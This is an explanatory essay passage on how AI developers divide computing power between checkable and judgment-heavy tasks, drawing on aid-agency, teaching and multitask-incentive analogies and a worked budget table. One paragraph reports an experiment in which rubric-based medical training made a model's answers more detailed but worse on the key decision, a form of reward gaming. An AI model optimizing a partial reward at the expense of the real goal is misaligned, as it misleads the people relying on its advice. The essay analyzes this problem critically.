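AI companies face some of the same trade-offs because they have limited engineering time and chips. An engineer who spends a month building tests for code can't spend that month finding people to judge legal advice. The experience of aid agencies and schools suggests that measurable work will attract more of both resources, especially if investors and customers watch benchmark scores as closely as Congress watched USAID's reports.

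But a model can reuse a skill, whereas a teacher's hour can be used only once. A model that has learned to check a proof still has that skill when it reviews a business plan, and experiments on small models found that training on mathematics improved conversation, though less than training on conversation did. Suppose a company trains a model with 50 units of computing power on judgment-heavy tasks and 50 on checkable ones. Each unit used on judgment-heavy tasks adds 1 point of skill at those tasks, and each unit used on checkable tasks adds 0.3 points to the same skill.

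| | Units for checkable tasks | Units for judgment-heavy tasks | Skill at judgment-heavy tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 50 | 65 |
| Company moves 20 units to checkable tasks | 70 | 30 | 51 |
| Company buys 50 more units for checkable tasks | 100 | 50 | 80 |

A company gets worse at judgment-heavy work if it moves resources from that work to coding, even though some skill carries over from coding, but it gets better if the resources for coding are new. A strong focus on code could therefore still improve advice if sales of coding tools pay for computing power that the company couldn't otherwise afford. Computing budgets have grown very quickly, so this is more plausible for AI than for a school with a fixed number of hours in the day.

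The analogy is closer when a single answer has several qualities and training rewards only some of them. In one experiment described earlier, training on medical rubrics made a model's answers more detailed but worse on the main decision, much as a teacher might neglect creative thinking to raise test scores. More computing power wouldn't fix this problem, because the model would only get better at earning the same reward.

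The fixed salary in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model has no exact equivalent in AI training. A teacher may still teach well without a bonus, but a model learns nothing from reinforcement learning without a reward. Developers can instead keep the incentive weak, as DeepSeek did by using preference-based rewards only near the end of R1's training.
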